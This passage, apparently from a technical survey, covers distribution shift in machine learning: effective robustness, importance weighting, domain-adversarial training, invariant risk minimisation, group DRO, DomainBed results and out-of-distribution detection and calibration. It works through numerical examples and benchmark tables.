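ObjectNet is closer to typical for shifts that researchers did not create artificially. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues compared the in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy of many models. On the rebuilt test sets and several other shifts, including the satellite images in WILDS, the models lay close to a straight line once both accuracies were rescaled with Φ⁻¹. Changing the architecture, the amount of training data or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line.

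This makes many claims of improved robustness hard to interpret. If a method raises accuracy on ImageNetV2 by three points, the gain may come entirely from higher accuracy on ImageNet, in which case any other method that raised ImageNet accuracy by the same amount would have worked as well.

Taori, Achal Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had proposed a measure that takes this into account. They fitted a curve β to models with ordinary training and defined the effective robustness of a model f as

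$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose that for ordinary models, out-of-distribution accuracy is 1.1 times in-distribution accuracy minus 20 points. A model with 76% in-distribution accuracy should then reach 63.6% on the new data. If a larger version reaches 80% in-distribution and 68% out-of-distribution, its effective robustness is zero, because the line predicts 68%. Now suppose that a different training method gives the original model 70% in-distribution accuracy and 63% out-of-distribution accuracy. The line predicts 57% on the new data, so effective robustness is +6 points, but the model is less accurate than before on both kinds of data. Taori and colleagues therefore also compared out-of-distribution accuracy before and after an intervention, and argued that a useful method should improve both this accuracy and effective robustness.

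"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (Taori et al., 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some of the models had been trained on adversarial examples or on corrupted or heavily altered images. Most of these methods gave little or no effective robustness (accuracy beyond what a model's score on the original test set predicts) on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and other natural shifts, even when they helped against artificial corruptions. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases but came nowhere near closing the accuracy gap.

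In 2019, Recht and colleagues found that the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was almost exactly as accurate on new images as their linear fit predicted from its accuracy on the original test set. Its resistance to small perturbations therefore gave it no advantage on the new images.

### Where the line breaks or reverses

Camelyon17 is the clearest exception in *Accuracy on the Line*. Networks with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new hospital. Neither averaging ten training runs for each model nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the spread, but strong data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced it. The single figure of 70% for the new hospital is therefore a poor predictor of any one network's accuracy there.

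A model with higher test accuracy can also do worse on new data if it relies more on a shortcut. Suppose stain colour predicts tumours correctly 95% of the time in the training hospitals but 20% of the time in a new one, while cell shape predicts them correctly 85% of the time everywhere. Someone choosing between a network that uses only colour and one that uses only shape by their accuracy on test data from the training hospitals would choose the colour network, even though it would be much less accurate in the new hospital.

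Damien Teney and colleagues reported in 2022 that higher in-distribution accuracy can go with lower accuracy on new data in real datasets, including Camelyon17, which contains tissue slides from several hospitals. They deliberately trained networks to differ from each other and found that some with lower in-distribution accuracy did better on slides from a new hospital. They argued that earlier studies had missed the pattern because ordinary training produces similar networks. In 2024, Amartya Sanyal and colleagues showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can also produce this negative relation.

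These exceptions raise doubts about the benchmarks. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that a dataset on which accuracies follow a rising line is a poor test of whether a method removes shortcuts, because relying on shortcuts evidently does not lower accuracy there. On this view, ImageNetV2 can test whether a model is good in general but not whether it has stopped using textures or backgrounds. Researchers can still use it to measure how much accuracy a model loses on new photographs.

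### The benchmarks after larger models

Networks from the 2010s had large gaps on ObjectNet and ImageNet-C, but some later models have much smaller ones. In 2022 Google researchers reported that CoCa, a model pretrained on billions of images with text, reached 86.3% on ImageNet and 82.7% on ObjectNet without training on either. In 2023 Meta's DINOv2, pretrained on 142 million images without labels, had a mean corruption error of 28.2% on ImageNet-C, compared with 76.7% for ResNet-50.

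Researchers still use WILDS. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) uses Camelyon17, iWildCam and the satellite images, along with corrupted pictures, to test whether a model's confidence still matches its accuracy after a shift. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) used the same three datasets because most other tests change one thing at a time. On datasets where they could control the changes, combining several shifts usually hurt more than a single one, but when one shift was very difficult, adding easier ones generally made little difference. Models pretrained on images and text did well on simple artificial pictures, even under shifts, and much worse on complex real-world data.

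Pretraining on web data also makes it harder to know whether a test image is new. ImageNetV2 consists of Flickr photographs, which a large web collection may well contain. To guard against this problem with ObjectNet in 2019, Barbu and colleagues prohibited training on its images and put a one-pixel red border around each so that others could search for copies in training sets.

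## Training methods meant to withstand distribution shift

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) does not account for how later data may differ from the training data. Since 2000, researchers have proposed many alternatives. Each assumes that something stays the same when the data changes, and can fail when that assumption is wrong. The methods also require different data. In domain adaptation, the developer has labelled training data, along with some unlabelled inputs from the new domain, such as images from the hospital that will use the model. In domain generalisation, the developer has labelled data from several training domains but nothing from the new one.

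### Weighting the training examples

In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed importance weighting, which assumes that only the distribution of inputs changes (covariate shift). If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of an input in the old and new data, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[L(f(x),y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,L(f(x),y)\right]$$

A developer can therefore estimate the loss on new data by multiplying the loss on each old example by q(x)/p(x).

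Suppose 10% of the patients in a training set are over 60, compared with 70% at a new hospital. Each older patient gets a weight of 0.7/0.1 = 7, and each younger one a weight of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. If a model is wrong about 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones, its error rate on the training data is 6.5%. The weighted error rate is 0.1 × 7 × 20% + 0.9 × ⅓ × 5% = 15.5%. This is the error rate to expect at the new hospital.

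Large weights make the estimate noisy. A common rule of thumb is that examples with weights w are worth about (Σw)²/Σw² unweighted ones. By this rule, 1,000 patients from the training set are worth only 200. If 1% of the patients were over 60 instead of 10%, the 1,000 would be worth about 20, because ten people would carry most of the weight.

The problem is much worse for images. Suppose each of 3,072 input values varies independently, and the new domain raises the average of each by a tenth of a standard deviation. The number of examples then shrinks by a factor of e^30.7, or about 20 trillion.

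Shimodaira showed that weighting helps when a model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, because the weights make it accurate where the new inputs lie. A model flexible enough to fit the true relation does not need weights if it has enough data. In 2019 Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found that weights have less effect on deep networks the longer training continues. Once a network classifies every training example correctly and confidently, little loss is left to reweight.

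### A bound on the error in a new domain

Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010) bounded the error of a classifier h on a new domain Q by three terms:

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)\le \mathrm{err}_P(h)+D+J$$

The first term is the error on the training domain P, which the developer can measure. D measures how much P and Q differ for the kind of classifier in use. It is the largest difference, across all pairs of such classifiers, between how often the two disagree on inputs from P and how often they disagree on inputs from Q. D can be estimated without labels. J is the lowest sum of errors on P and Q that any single classifier of that kind can reach, and measuring it would require labels from Q.

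To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest total error on P and Q. On Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher on Q than on P, and on P they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound. With 5% error on P, D = 10% and J = 3%, the error on Q is at most 18%.

### Making the domains look alike

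Domain-adversarial training, which Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues described in 2016, tries to reduce D. The network first turns an image into a list of features Φ(x). A label classifier w predicts the class from these features, and a domain classifier v predicts which domain the image came from. Training solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \max_{v}\ \left[L_{\text{label}}(w,\Phi)-\mu\,L_{\text{domain}}(v,\Phi)\right]$$

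Training adjusts the domain classifier to lower its loss, and the feature extractor to raise that loss while keeping the classes apart. If the domain classifier ends up doing no better than chance, the two domains probably have similar features, and D is small for classifiers that use those features.

But removing the differences between domains can increase J. Suppose 5% of patients at the training hospital have pneumonia and 30% at the new one. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses them will flag the same share of patients at each. For example, a classifier that flags 5% is wrong about at least 25% of the new patients. Whatever share it flags, its error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 25 percentage points, so J is at least that large. Han Zhao and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2019.

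The method can also fail when class frequencies are equal. Training could match cats in the old domain with dogs in the new one, so that D = 0 but the error rate on the new images is 100%. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested domain-adversarial training and related methods on data with shortcuts and very few unlabelled images from the new domain. Some did worse than ERM, which the paper attributes to the methods often matching backgrounds or colours instead of objects. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, warn that strong matching can also erase information needed to locate objects. They add that Ben-David's bound does not carry over to object detection, partly because a detector itself selects which regions of an image to classify.

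### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed looking for a relation between features and labels that stays the same across domains, which they call environments. Suppose 80% of cows in pictures from one country stand on grass, and 90% in pictures from another. Pooling the pictures hides this difference, but keeping them apart reveals that the link between cows and grass is unstable. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which one classifier w is the best possible in every training environment e:

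$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every }e$$

R_e is the average loss in environment e. This problem is too hard to solve directly, so the practical version fixes the classifier at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_e\left[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_e(w\cdot\Phi)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

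The derivative measures how the loss changes when all the predictions become slightly more confident. If it is zero in every environment, the predictions have the right level of confidence in each.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of digits in two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. They switched the label of a quarter of the images at random, so a digit's shape matches its label 75% of the time. They then coloured the digits red or green so that colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

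ERM trains on pooled data in which colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time. Colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11%, so the best guess when the two disagree is to follow colour. This gives 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test environment, while a classifier that used only shape would get 75% in both.

| Training on Colored MNIST | Training environments | Test environment |
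|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The penalty works because no level of confidence in colour suits both training environments. A classifier that uses only colour and is 85% confident is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in the other. The derivatives are about 0.087 and −0.087, so the penalty, which is the sum of their squares, is 0.015. A classifier that uses only shape and is 75% confident has no penalty, but its total loss is higher by 0.28. It therefore scores better than the colour classifier under IRM only if λ is above about 19, and better than the best classifier that combines colour and shape only if λ is above about 60.

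Minimising the loss in the worst training environment would not have worked here, because colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time even in the training environment where it is less reliable, compared with 75% for shape. Arjovsky and colleagues proved more generally that such worst-case training amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' losses, so the resulting model can still rely on a feature that is useful in all of them.

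IRM's guarantee, however, covers only linear models and requires many environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed how IRM can fail. In their linear model, IRM can prefer a classifier that relies on spurious features if there are no more training environments than spurious features. Colored MNIST is an easy case because it has two training environments and one spurious feature. A nonlinear network can use the stable features on inputs like those in the training data and the spurious ones on all others. Its penalty is then almost zero, but on sufficiently different data it makes the same mistakes as an ERM network. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022), Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues found a similar pattern on Colored MNIST, where most methods achieved invariance only on the training domains.

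A better choice of training environments can make a special method unnecessary. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time there, standard methods still did badly in the environment where the colour-label relationship was reversed. When it agreed only 20% of the time, their worst results came much closer to their typical ones. This is expected if the training data are simply pooled, because colour matches the label in 80% of the data with the first addition, more often than shape does, but in only 63% with the second.

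### Protecting the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses labels for the spurious feature as well as the class. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced it for deep networks in 2019 and tested it on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Class and background together define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group g:

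$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x),y)\mid g\right]$$

The method gives each group a weight. At every step, it raises the weights of groups with high loss, rescales all the weights to add up to one, and updates the network on the weighted loss. This can work where worst-case training over environments cannot, because two of the groups contain only birds on the "wrong" background, and a network that relies on the background does badly on both.

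ERM reached about 97% average accuracy on the test images but only 60% in the worst group. Group DRO with the usual training settings raised worst-group accuracy to about 77%. Both networks fitted their training images perfectly, which left little training loss in any group. Byrd and Lipton found the same obstacle for importance weights. With a strong penalty on large parameters, which kept the network from memorising the small groups, group DRO reached about 85%. An extra correction for group size raised this to about 90%.

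In 2022 Polina Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained in the ordinary way and retrained only its last layer, using a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from about 75% to 93%, compared with 91% for group DRO. The original network had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Last-layer retraining also takes far less computation than group DRO. The accuracy comparison slightly favours it, however, because it trained on validation images that group DRO used only for choosing settings.

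Both methods require someone to know what the shortcut is and label it, at least for a few hundred images. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) instead breaks the correlation in the training data. It cuts out the object in each image and uses an image generator to paint four new backgrounds. This method also requires someone to know that the background is the shortcut.

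### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with eight of these methods under the same conditions. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven datasets, including PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. For each domain in a dataset, they trained networks on the other domains and tested them on the one left out. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and left-out domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

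They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings. The first picks the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. The second picks the settings with the highest accuracy on training domains that are left out of training one at a time. The third picks the settings with the highest accuracy on images from the test domain. A developer would not have those images, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not count the third rule as a valid benchmark. They allowed it only one accuracy check on the test domain per choice of settings.

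| Method | Average, tuned on training domains | Average, tuned on test domain | Colored MNIST, tuned on training domains | Colored MNIST, tuned on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.4% | 68.2% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| CORAL (matches means and covariances of features) | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

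No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any of the three rules. Group DRO used whole domains as its groups here, so its result does not contradict the gains on Waterbirds.

The Colored MNIST columns show how much the choice of settings matters. When the reversed environment is hidden, relying on colour raises accuracy on the training domains, so tuning on those domains favours settings that give IRM's penalty little effect. The 52% is an average over three runs, each with a different environment hidden. When either of the other two is hidden, the reversed one is in the training data and colour is no longer useful. A classifier that uses shape in those two cases and colour when the reversed environment is hidden would average (75 + 75 + 10)/3 = 53%.

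ERM also beat the best earlier published averages on four datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% compared with 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this came from a larger network, random changes to the training images, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They note that the same techniques might improve the other methods. Much of the earlier progress may therefore have come from comparing new methods with a weak version of ERM. The conference version, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), claims only that ERM leads on average, and lists a competitor at 87.8% on PACS.

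Other researchers found problems with DomainBed itself. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that DomainBed's published code and random seeds did not reproduce its published results because they produced different settings. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that networks pretrained on ImageNet may already contain information about a supposedly unseen domain. ERM's results on PACS fit this concern, with scores of 97.8% on held-out photographs and 79.1% on held-out sketches.

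### Whether the benchmarks can show a benefit

The datasets in DomainBed differ in what changes between domains. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In diversity shift, the new domain has kinds of images missing from the training data, as in PACS. In correlation shift, a feature's link with the label changes, as in Colored MNIST. IRM addresses only correlation shift, so its average score over seven datasets is a poor test of the method. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that special methods do best when the spurious feature is simple and shifts strongly, as in Colored MNIST and Waterbirds. Even on these datasets, more data can reduce the benefit. On the paper's version of Colored MNIST, IRM led ERM by 72% to 69% with 500 training examples and by 91% to 90% with 2,000.

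Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, doubt that benchmarks with accuracy on the line can reveal a benefit from removing spurious features. Colored MNIST also helps to explain why. If colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in the test environment instead of 10%, the classifier that uses colour would be 80% accurate and the one that uses shape would be 75% accurate. The shift would lower the colour classifier's accuracy by five points, but ignoring colour would still be a mistake. The shape classifier is more accurate only if colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time. More generally, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* argues that a useful test has to reverse the spurious correlation or weaken it enough.

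Salaudeen and colleagues proved that benchmarks that meet their conditions for a useful test do not show accuracy on the line, but many datasets in DomainBed and WILDS do. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a case where removing a shortcut would matter. A network learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so it could miss patients not yet treated.

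This is a good reason not to conclude from DomainBed that invariance methods are useless, but it does not show that they work. A developer whose new data resembles these benchmarks still has little reason to use them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averages can hide harmful shortcuts even in such data. They searched standard test sets for images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse, and found subsets that sometimes included more than half of the test set. A search for this pattern tends to find it, so these subsets are weaker evidence than groups chosen in advance would be.

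### The same comparison with video and sound

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the DomainBed comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks with nine methods, including ERM, on six datasets, and chose settings using only the training domains. The table gives average accuracy for two of the specialized methods. The last column shows accuracy for networks trained on the target domain itself.

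| Task | ERM | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions (video and sound) | 59.8% | 63.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults (vibration and sound) | 69.9% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment (video, sound and text) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 62.3% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that methods designed for distribution shift offer only marginal gains over empirical risk minimization (ERM) and that none is best everywhere. MBCD, for example, did best on kitchen actions with video and sound but worst of the nine methods on motor faults.

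When trained on several domains, MOOSA had a higher average score than ERM on every task and combination of inputs, by one to eight points. MOOSA trains the network on extra tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another and solving jigsaw puzzles made from several kinds. These tasks do not depend on finding a relation that is stable across domains. MOOSA's gain was largest on motor faults, but even there it closed less than a third of the gap between ERM and a network trained on the target domain.

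## Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on cats and dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane as a cat or a dog. More robust training can't fix this, because neither label is correct. The classifier could instead abstain, for example by passing the photograph to a person. To do so, it needs a detector, a rule that scores each input and rejects it if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

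Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, though the name is broader than the usual task. Benchmarks mostly test whether a detector rejects inputs from classes missing from the training data. A blurred photograph of a dog also comes from a different distribution, but developers usually want the classifier to label it "dog". Most of these tests involve no attacker, unlike those in which Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors of adversarial examples.

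### Low confidence as a warning

A network turns its class scores f₁, …, f_K into probabilities with the softmax function, and its confidence is the highest of them:

$$\max_k p_k(x),\qquad p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}}$$

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed rejecting inputs on which a network has low confidence. Networks can be very confident about meaningless inputs. For example, a digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. But its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so ranking inputs by confidence helped separate digits from noise, even though a score was uninformative on its own.

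The usual measure of such a ranking is the AUROC, which is the AUC from the pneumonia study with familiar and unfamiliar inputs in place of X-rays with and without pneumonia. Suppose three familiar images have confidences of 99%, 90% and 60%, and two unfamiliar ones have 95% and 50%. The familiar image has the higher confidence in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

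Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline had an AUROC of 95% for detecting photographs of scenes given to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and 85% for detecting printed letters given to a classifier of handwritten digits. It did worse when the unfamiliar inputs were more similar to the training data. Its AUROC was only 61% for detecting words from blogs given to a grammar model trained on newspaper text.

A detector in use also needs a threshold. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, set it so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass too. This share is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about 40 methods, instead set the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly rejected. Swapping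 the roles of familiar and unfamiliar inputs leaves the AUROC unchanged but can change the FPR95, so readers have to check which version a paper uses.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 95%, and 100 of every 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, their averages are 2.33 standard deviations apart. The table shows the results at four thresholds.

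| Threshold rejects | Unfamiliar inputs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of unfamiliar inputs | 95 | about 2,450 | 4% |
| 5% of familiar inputs | 75 | 495 | 13% |
| 1% of familiar inputs | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| 0.1% of familiar inputs | 22 | 10 | 69% |

Only the last threshold produces mostly genuine alarms, and it misses 78 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs. If half of all inputs were unfamiliar, 79% of the alarms at the first threshold would be genuine.

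Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the AUROC is a poor guide when one group is much larger than the other. So they also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the threshold loosens to catch more unfamiliar inputs. In one test on news stories, where 4.5% of the texts came from unfamiliar topics, the AUROC was 92% but the second measure was only 56%.

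### Energy and distance

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Scores of 10, 5 and 5 give the same confidence as scores of 5, 0 and 0, about 98.7%. Liu and colleagues proposed a score that also reflects their overall level, which they call the energy:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$$

The energies in this example are −10.01 and −5.01, and the detector rejects inputs with high energy. Liu and colleagues give a real case in which a CIFAR-10 classifier was 100% confident about a CIFAR-10 photograph and 99% confident about a picture of a house number. The energies were −11.19 for the photograph and −7.11 for the house number.

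On six sets of unfamiliar images, energy lowered the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six sets. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two scores on CIFAR-10 with another network and other test images, the AUROCs differed by half a point or less. Energy may still help elsewhere, as *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) reports that it improved on softmax confidence for photographs of plant diseases.

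Liu and colleagues argue that energy follows the probability density of the inputs, so rare inputs have high energy. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because adding the same number to all of an image's class scores changes its energy but not its class probabilities or cross-entropy loss.

Other detectors use the network's features, usually the activations of the last layer before the class scores. The Mahalanobis score compares the features e(x) with the average features μ_c of each class c:

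$$s(x)=-\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix Σ describes how the features of the training images vary, and dividing by it makes a deviation count for more where the training images vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An image two units from the class average along the first feature has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1. An image two units away along the second has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16, so the detector would reject the second image first. KNN, a simpler alternative, measures the distance to the nearest training images, but it has to store the features of the training set.

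### Training with examples of the unfamiliar

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a second dataset to training, made up of images or texts that belong to none of the classes. The network learns to classify the familiar examples and to be unsure about the others:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\left[L(f(x),y)\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{out}}\left[L(f(x'),u)\right]$$

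Here u gives every class the same probability, and α sets the weight of the second term. With ten classes, that term is lowest when the network gives each class 10%.

Liu and colleagues similarly used outliers in training to raise the energy of unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10, this cut the FPR95 from 33% to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal solution of this training is equivalent to an ordinary classifier that separates the training data from the chosen outliers. Training such a classifier does not ensure that it will recognise other kinds of outliers.

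Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less robust. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a CIFAR-10 network was trained with it, accuracy on shifted images of the familiar classes fell by more than 10%. The network had learned to assign low confidence to many kinds of images, including some it could otherwise have classified.

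### Confidence under growing shift

Abstaining at low confidence also helps with familiar classes if the confidence can be trusted. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The expected calibration error sorts N predictions into groups B_s of similar confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_s\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_s)-\mathrm{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

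If a model averages 95% confidence and 90% accuracy on 800 of 1,000 predictions, and 60% confidence and 50% accuracy on the other 200, its calibration error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percentage points.

Developers can reduce this error with temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. Dividing scores of 4 and 0 by 2 lowers the confidence from 98% to 88% without changing the predicted class. But the held-out data come from the same source as the training data, so the constant may not suit data from other sources.

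*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under 16 kinds of image corruption at five intensities. Both got worse as the corruption grew. Temperature scaling worked well on the original test images and under mild corruption, but its calibration error rose sharply under stronger corruption.

Ensembles did best at the larger shifts. Ovadia and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points and averaged their probabilities. Averaging lowers confidence when the networks disagree. If three networks are each 99% sure of a different class, the average probability for each of those classes is about a third. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks, and a single network with twice as many filters did not match the ensemble under medium or strong corruption. The ensembles'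 calibration still worsened as the shift grew. Most of the methods tested remained confident on unfamiliar data, such as when digit classifiers were given printed letters.

Li and colleagues object to using disagreement between plausible models to detect unfamiliar inputs, because this disagreement shrinks as training data grow, even though unfamiliar inputs remain. When they fitted a last layer on fixed features for three classes, more data made detection worse. Deep ensembles may not follow the same pattern, because additional familiar data need not make networks agree about unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with nearly equal test accuracy can behave quite differently on shifted images.

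### Near and far classes

*OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, divides unfamiliar classes into near and far. Near classes differ from the training data only in what the images show, while far classes also look obviously different. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, bottles and apples are near, and digits and textures are far. The table gives AUROCs from the later version by Zhang and colleagues, in which ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

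| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 83.3% | 90.1% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 82.5% | 90.9% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 61.9% | 74.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| KNN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 81.6% | 93.2% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH (removes most activations in a late layer) | 75.3% | 78.5% | 82.4% | 93.9% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
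| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 84.8% | 89.0% | – | – |

No method scores best on every dataset. In the table, ASH has the highest scores on ImageNet and the lowest on CIFAR-10. On unfamiliar classes that resemble ImageNet's, it beats the 2016 baseline by only about two points. Combining it with AugMix, which trains on randomly altered images, raised that score to 82.2%, the highest that Zhang and colleagues measured.

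Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far by how hard detectors found them, which partly explains the gap in scores between the two groups. They sorted the CIFAR test sets by content, and near classes in those sets are not always harder to detect. On CIFAR-100, softmax confidence scored 80.3% on near classes and 77.8% on far ones.

Some earlier results were too optimistic because researchers had used the test images to choose settings. Zhang and colleagues list the original Mahalanobis paper among these studies, which may partly explain why the method does so badly here. They also found that in the first version of OpenOOD, some methods were trained on outlier classes that reappeared in the tests.

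Scores fell again when Zhang and colleagues added corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and ImageNetV2 images to the test's familiar images. Most methods lost more than ten points on near classes, and the score for softmax confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The detectors were rejecting dogs and cars because the pictures looked unusual. Some of these rejections would be harmless, since the classifier correctly labelled only 54% of the enlarged set of familiar images.

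### Tuned for one kind of novelty

The outlier-exposure scores depend partly on which outliers the network saw in training. Zhang and colleagues note that the training outliers for CIFAR-100 closely resembled one of the near test sets. Outlier exposure led there with 88.3%, but several methods that used no outliers did better on far classes.

Li and colleagues tested this dependence by training a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the third class, but often not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

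The same problem affects distances between features. Li and colleagues selected the 32 directions in a network's feature space that best separated ImageNet from one set of unfamiliar classes. Using these directions improved the Mahalanobis score's performance on that set but worsened it on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports a similar limit in factory inspection, where random natural photographs were not very informative as training outliers for finding defects.

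### Why no detector can catch every shift

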